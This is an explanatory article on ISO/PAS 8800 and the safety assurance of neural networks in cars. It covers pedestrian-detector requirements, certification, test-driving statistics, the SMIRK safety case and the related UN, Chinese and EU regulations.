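The example below is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images for a city car's emergency braking system. The steps come from ISO/PAS 8800, but the detector and its numbers are illustrative.

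**Requirements.** Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, so the team starts with requirements from the vehicle's safety engineers. "Detect pedestrians in time to brake" is too vague to test, so the team might refine it to "do not lose a pedestrian within 40 metres for longer than 0.3 seconds". A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. Unlike a limit on the average error rate, this requirement rules out a long run of missed frames.

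The team also defines the input space, the range of conditions the network must handle, which might include rain, street lighting, wheelchairs and people pushing bicycles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), requirements should also draw on safety analyses and on insufficiencies found during operation, so the team will return to this step.

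This step depends heavily on the engineers who supply the original requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. It argues that no one has done this for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over.

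**Architecture.** Next, the team chooses the network type and the safeguards around it. It might add a lidar check for solid objects and calibrate the network's confidence scores so that detections scored at 90% are correct about nine times out of ten. ISO's draft also covered knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. If the team uses distillation to fit the detector onto the car's chip, it needs to check for differences between the two networks' outputs.

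ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, covering requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. The team begins with a dataset safety analysis, which looks for ways the data could make the network unsafe. For example, the team might find that some annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and others as a cyclist. After verifying the finished dataset against its requirements, the team validates it, for instance by checking whether the images resemble the streets where the car will drive.

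This brings back some of the structure of the V-model, but most of the checks now apply to the data instead of the code.

The team tests the network alone, then as part of the AI system, using simulations and real driving. A network can have a high overall detection rate and still miss many people in one group. Suppose the network detects 9,900 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test images, or 99%. If 60 of the 100 misses are among the 200 people pushing bicycles, the network misses 30% of that group and only 0.4% of everyone else.

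In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) consider elaborate risk calculations impractical for networks with many layers and prefer to count correct and incorrect classifications. Such counts are easy to produce and repeat, but they give a missed person 10 metres away the same weight as one 100 metres away, so developers also have to evaluate how much each type of error matters for safety.

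**Safety analysis.** The team then investigates why the misses cluster. The inconsistent labels might be one cause, and a shortage of night-time images another. The team corrects the labels, collects more images, retrains the network and repeats all the tests, including those for groups on which the network had previously performed well.

**Assurance argument.** All this work has to support a structured argument that the detector is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes building this argument as an activity that spans the lifecycle, so the team should not leave it until the end. For example, the team might claim that the test images represent the city's streets and cite the dataset validation as evidence.

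The example argument in ISO's draft also includes "assurance claim points", where the team explains why an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence deserves confidence. For example, if the argument depends on the test images being independent of the training images, the team might show that the two sets come from different journeys.

After release, the team collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the safety argument. It might find, for example, that the detector often misses people on a new type of electric scooter. The company could restrict the function while the team retrains the network. The new version needs validation and approval before it goes into customers' cars.

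### Flexibility and weak arguments

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. Its main limit, which ISO acknowledges, is that it cannot set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low remaining risk, because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly.

There are good reasons not to make specific tests compulsory. A battery estimator and a pedestrian detector need different evidence, and a required test could soon become obsolete. If ISO had required tests to activate a certain percentage of a network's neurons, for example, teams might have spent years meeting a target that provides little evidence of safety.

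But this freedom allows weak arguments. The team that builds the detector also proposes its metrics, thresholds and evidence, and has an interest in choosing ones the detector can meet. Under ISO 26262, an assessor can ask why a team left out a highly recommended method. ISO/PAS 8800 has conformity requirements and covers how to evaluate an assurance argument, but it lacks detailed criteria for acceptable risk, so a lot depends on the assessor's skill and independence. The flexibility was probably unavoidable in 2024, but a team's claim to have followed ISO/PAS 8800 is fairly weak until someone has examined its argument.

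*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and considers delayed steering as a hazard. It finds the solutions in both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for these models. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people want it to.

### Related documents and the planned ISO 8800 series

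ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions across all industries. The report classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how far existing safety standards can apply to it.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on the design, testing and operation of level 3 systems and of level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their permitted conditions. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to both levels.

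ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, just over a year after publishing it. ISO has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it as a PAS and now plans a series of full International Standards called ISO 8800. It registered the first two parts, both titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms and concepts for the series, and Part 2 will set out general requirements and a safety lifecycle for AI.

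ISO is preparing a separate technical report, TR 25016, that may give developers worked examples. According to DIN's project listing, work on it began on 2 June 2026, and it will apply the existing ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

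## Can a neural network in a car be certified as safe?

ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone against them. Private assessors do that, including UL Solutions, SGS, exida and the German testing companies TÜV Rheinland and DEKRA. When a carmaker announces "ISO 8800 certification", one of these companies has examined something and found that it conforms to the standard, and the certificate's value depends mostly on what the assessor examined.

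A safety certificate can cover a company's process, a finished product or a single component. A process certificate for a company that builds pedestrian detectors means that an assessor found its procedures adequate, for example its rules for checking training images. The assessor may never have looked at how often any particular detector misses people.

### What the ISO/PAS 8800 certificates cover

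At least three of these four certificates are for processes:

| Company | Assessor | Reported | What the assessor examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Robotics | exida | April 2025 | AI safety process |
| Geely | SGS-TÜV Saar | August 2025 | AI safety process |
| XPeng | UL Solutions | May 2026 | Not stated |
| Dongfeng | TÜV Rheinland | August 2026 | Management processes of its research and development centre |

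The companies compete to be first. The Chinese technology news site Laoyaoba called the certificate for Horizon Robotics, which makes driving chips and software, the first and only one in the world. Four months later, *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely* (Awan, 2025) described the carmaker's certificate as the world's first.

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, is the least clear case. According to Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Earns ISO 8800 Certification* (2026), it was the second Chinese company to get the certificate, after Horizon Robotics, but that count overlooks Geely. The article quotes neither XPeng nor UL Solutions and does not specify whether the assessment covered a process, a driving system or one network. It also describes the standard as setting concrete technical requirements for AI, although ISO acknowledges that it could not set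 detailed ones. Unless XPeng or UL Solutions publishes the assessment's scope, it would be unwise to treat the certificate as a finding about how XPeng's cars drive.

Product certificates exist for ISO 26262. In January 2026 the carmaker GAC announced in a press release that SGS had certified the control system of its Quark electric drive to ASIL D (*GAC's Quark Electric Drive Achieves the World's First DAkkS ASIL D*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, 2026). Engineers can specify in advance how a motor should be controlled, so an assessor can check the product against that specification, but there is no complete specification for a pedestrian detector.

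TÜV Rheinland (2026) lists product certification as a separate service from its audits of management systems. Assessors also certify individuals. UL Solutions' *ISO/PAS 8800:2024 Road vehicles* names engineers who hold a personal qualification in the standard. A company can employ several qualified engineers without anyone having assessed its cars.

Assessors also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because the companies they assess are their customers. UL Solutions sells training and consulting to companies that want to comply with ISO/PAS 8800, and DEKRA's *AI in vehicles* (2025) advertises training alongside assessment and certification. This does not make the certificates worthless, and accreditation bodies supervise many assessors. But this commercial interest matters more for ISO/PAS 8800 than for most standards, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves so much to the assessor's judgement.

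### Does ISO/PAS 8800 explain how to reach an ASIL?

CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objected in *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) that ISO 26262 has ASILs but no specific guidance for machine learning, while ISO/PAS 8800 has guidance for machine learning but does not define how an AI system achieves an ASIL. A team whose detector has to meet an ASIL B requirement therefore knows how serious the hazard is but not how much evidence it needs to show that the detector meets the requirement.

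ISO's partial defence is that ASILs apply to malfunctions, whereas gaps in a detector's training fall under ISO 21448, which uses acceptance criteria instead. On this view, asking for the ASIL of a detector's accuracy confuses the two standards. This does not help the team much, though, because ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the acceptance criterion either.

To fill the gap, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD proposed adding three phases to the development lifecycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. The output of each phase must have defined properties, such as robustness, interpretability and sensible handling of uncertainty, and the development team tests for these with methods suited to machine learning. The more effective the test methods, the higher the ASIL the team can claim for the component. Gracić and Pawelke took this idea from IEC 61508, which rates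 the rigour of test methods.

Development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme. One developer says it exposed "white spots" in the data selected for a model, and another expects it to reduce late testing in the car. Both work for Volkswagen, which owns CARIAD, and CARIAD gives no figures for how much safer the resulting models are.

The difficult step is deciding how effective a test method is. Engineers have decades of experience with which reviews and tests find mistakes in code, but much less with methods such as testing a detector on artificially blurred images. A method may also find many errors but miss the dangerous ones.

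### Attempts to set a number

A project led jointly by Chinese and US experts, with specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries, aims to set quantitative targets. China Radio International reported in September 2026 that China's standards administration had approved its start (*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026)). The experts plan requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and datasets, as well as layers of diagnosis and redundancy.

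Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. If a car had four subsystems, any of which could cause a failure alone, an equal split would allow each one failure per 40,000 hours.

Li did not define a failure, and the limit means little without a definition. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, the limit would permit 100 failures daily. That could be acceptable if a failure means the car stops safely at the roadside, but not if it means the car hits someone. The limit is also 10,000 times looser than the usual ASIL D target for hardware, but that target counts only violations of a safety goal, so the two may measure quite different things.

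ISO has a project on a similar subject, a technical report with the planned number ISO/AWI TR 25026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* gives 2 June 2026 as its start date and assigns it to ISO's working group on safety and AI. (TR 25016, the planned collection of use cases, is a different document.)

The two projects may be the same, since both concern metrics and began within a few months of each other. But DIN does not name the project's leaders, and the Chinese report gives no ISO number. There is also some evidence that the projects differ, because Li described a standard with concrete requirements, whereas an ISO technical report can only provide information. If they are the same, the limit of one failure in 10,000 hours could only be guidance.

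### How much driving would prove it?

Suppose a company wants to demonstrate a failure rate by driving test cars and counting failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λ*T*)

The company wants a test long enough that a car with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing it without a failure. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives *T* = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. This is known as the "rule of three" because the test length needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the target rate.

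| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 failure in 1 million hours | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million | 82 years |

A large company could therefore test Li's limit quite easily, while the ASIL D hardware figure is out of reach for a test fleet.

These hours assume that the car has no failures during the test. One failure raises the first requirement from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Failures are also likely unless the car is much better than Li's limit. A car that fails once in 20,000 hours on average is twice as good as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be almost 30 times better than the limit.

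The calculation also depends on three assumptions, and neural networks put pressure on all of them:

- **The failures are independent.** A network that misses one cyclist at dusk will probably miss others, so failures may arrive in clusters. A clean test is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.
- **The test driving is representative.** Suppose a detector fails once per 100 hours in snow, and snow makes up 2% of customers' driving. Its overall rate is one failure in 5,000 hours, twice Li's limit. A fleet that tested only in summer could drive 30,000 hours without noticing.
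- **The software does not change.** Strictly, the count restarts at zero whenever the company retrains the network. A company that updates its software every month could never accumulate 300 million hours on one version with a test fleet.

Tests can also miss failures. If a network stops detecting a pedestrian for two seconds but the person stays on the pavement, the car drives on normally and the test records no failure. Companies can look for such cases by comparing the camera's output with lidar data, but both sensors can miss the same person.

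Simulation can supply many more hours of driving, and tests can concentrate on difficult situations instead of empty motorways. But the company has to show that the simulator resembles the road, and it can't convert results from difficult situations into a failure rate without knowing how common those situations are.

### A safety case in full: SMIRK

Driving alone cannot prove a very low failure rate, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance argument, or safety case. Companies rarely publish theirs, but *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine learning component. The safety case predates ISO/PAS 8800 and follows AMLAS, a University of York method that builds the argument in six stages, from the scope and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment.

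SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. A radar first detects an object on a collision course. A neural network called YOLOv5 then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the second does not flag the image as unlike the training data. The second network is a safety cage of the kind discussed at the workshops, and is meant here to prevent braking for objects that are not people.

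The team turned "brake for pedestrians" into requirements it could test. The detector had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. It also had to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames. The second requirement is stricter. If a detector found pedestrians in exactly 93% of frames and its misses were independent, only about 96% of sequences would pass.

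The safety cage can wrongly reject an image of a real person, such as someone in unfamiliar clothing, and cancel braking that the car needed. A cautious cage therefore reduces one hazard but increases the risk that the car fails to brake for a person.

The data is the weakest part of SMIRK's safety argument. The team generated the images and tested the system in the simulator, using a deliberately simple setting of a rural road in clear daylight. This evidence can support a claim that SMIRK works in that simulated setting. A claim about real streets would need evidence that simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones, which the safety case was never meant to provide. SMIRK is still useful because outsiders can read the whole argument and find this weakness themselves, which they cannot do with a certificate.

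Later projects apply ISO/PAS 8800 itself. The 2025 case study applies it to a battery charge estimator, a much simpler function than pedestrian detection, and Volkswagen's teams use CARIAD's scheme to supplement the standard. Unlike SMIRK, neither provides a public safety case for a pedestrian detector.

### Does the law require any of these standards?

New rules for automated driving rely on safety cases too, but they do not appear to make an ISO certificate compulsory. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, report. It sets common requirements for automated driving systems. The vehicle-regulation database entry GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal's main obligations for a manufacturer:

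- run a safety management system
- validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- document a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task
- monitor vehicles after release and report problems.

This list does not include certification to ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 8800, though a manufacturer could still cite either standard in its safety case. Japan's representative said the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. A regulator will therefore have to decide whether a company's argument is good enough, much as an ISO/PAS 8800 assessor does.

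A global technical regulation does not bind carmakers until a country puts it into national law. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its vehicle standards over the coming years. The US road safety agency asked for public comments before the vote (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)). The forum also adopted a parallel UN Regulation, apparently No. 185, under which authorities can approve vehicles with automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs).

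China has gone further and issued a mandatory national standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems but excludes automated parking. The industry ministry says the standard includes safety assurance throughout the product's life and tests in simulation, on test sites and on roads (China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026)). Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The ministry said earlier that China's standards would build on the UN regulation and add more detailed technical requirements (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). The ministry's description of the new standard does not mention ISO certificates.

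Internet Info Agency nevertheless reports that the EU has built ISO/PAS 8800 into its approval process for level 4 systems, and that a draft revision of China's market access rules requires compliance with the standard's data safety requirements. The agency names no EU regulation, and the Chinese revision is not yet law. TÜV Rheinland, which would gain customers from a legal requirement, claims only that evidence prepared under the standard "may also be relevant" for type approval and product liability. This makes the agency's stronger claim doubtful.

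In the EU, a new type of car needs approval under Regulation 2018/858 before it can go on sale. The EU's AI Act classifies AI safety components in these vehicles as high-risk but, as adopted in 2024, does not apply most of its high-risk obligations to them directly. Under Article 107, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules under the type-approval regulation. DEKRA concludes that type approval can cover driver assistance systems without an additional third-party assessment, but it also advises suppliers to meet the Act's requirements and set up an AI management system. This advice may be prudent, but it goes beyond what the 2024 text requires of carmakers.

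The UN and Chinese rules are for automated driving, so they do not cover a car whose only neural network is in its emergency braking assistant. Such a car is subject to other rules, such as UN Regulation No. 152, which requires track tests in which the car must brake for a dummy pedestrian. These tests have pass/fail criteria, but they cover only a few situations that every manufacturer knows in advance.
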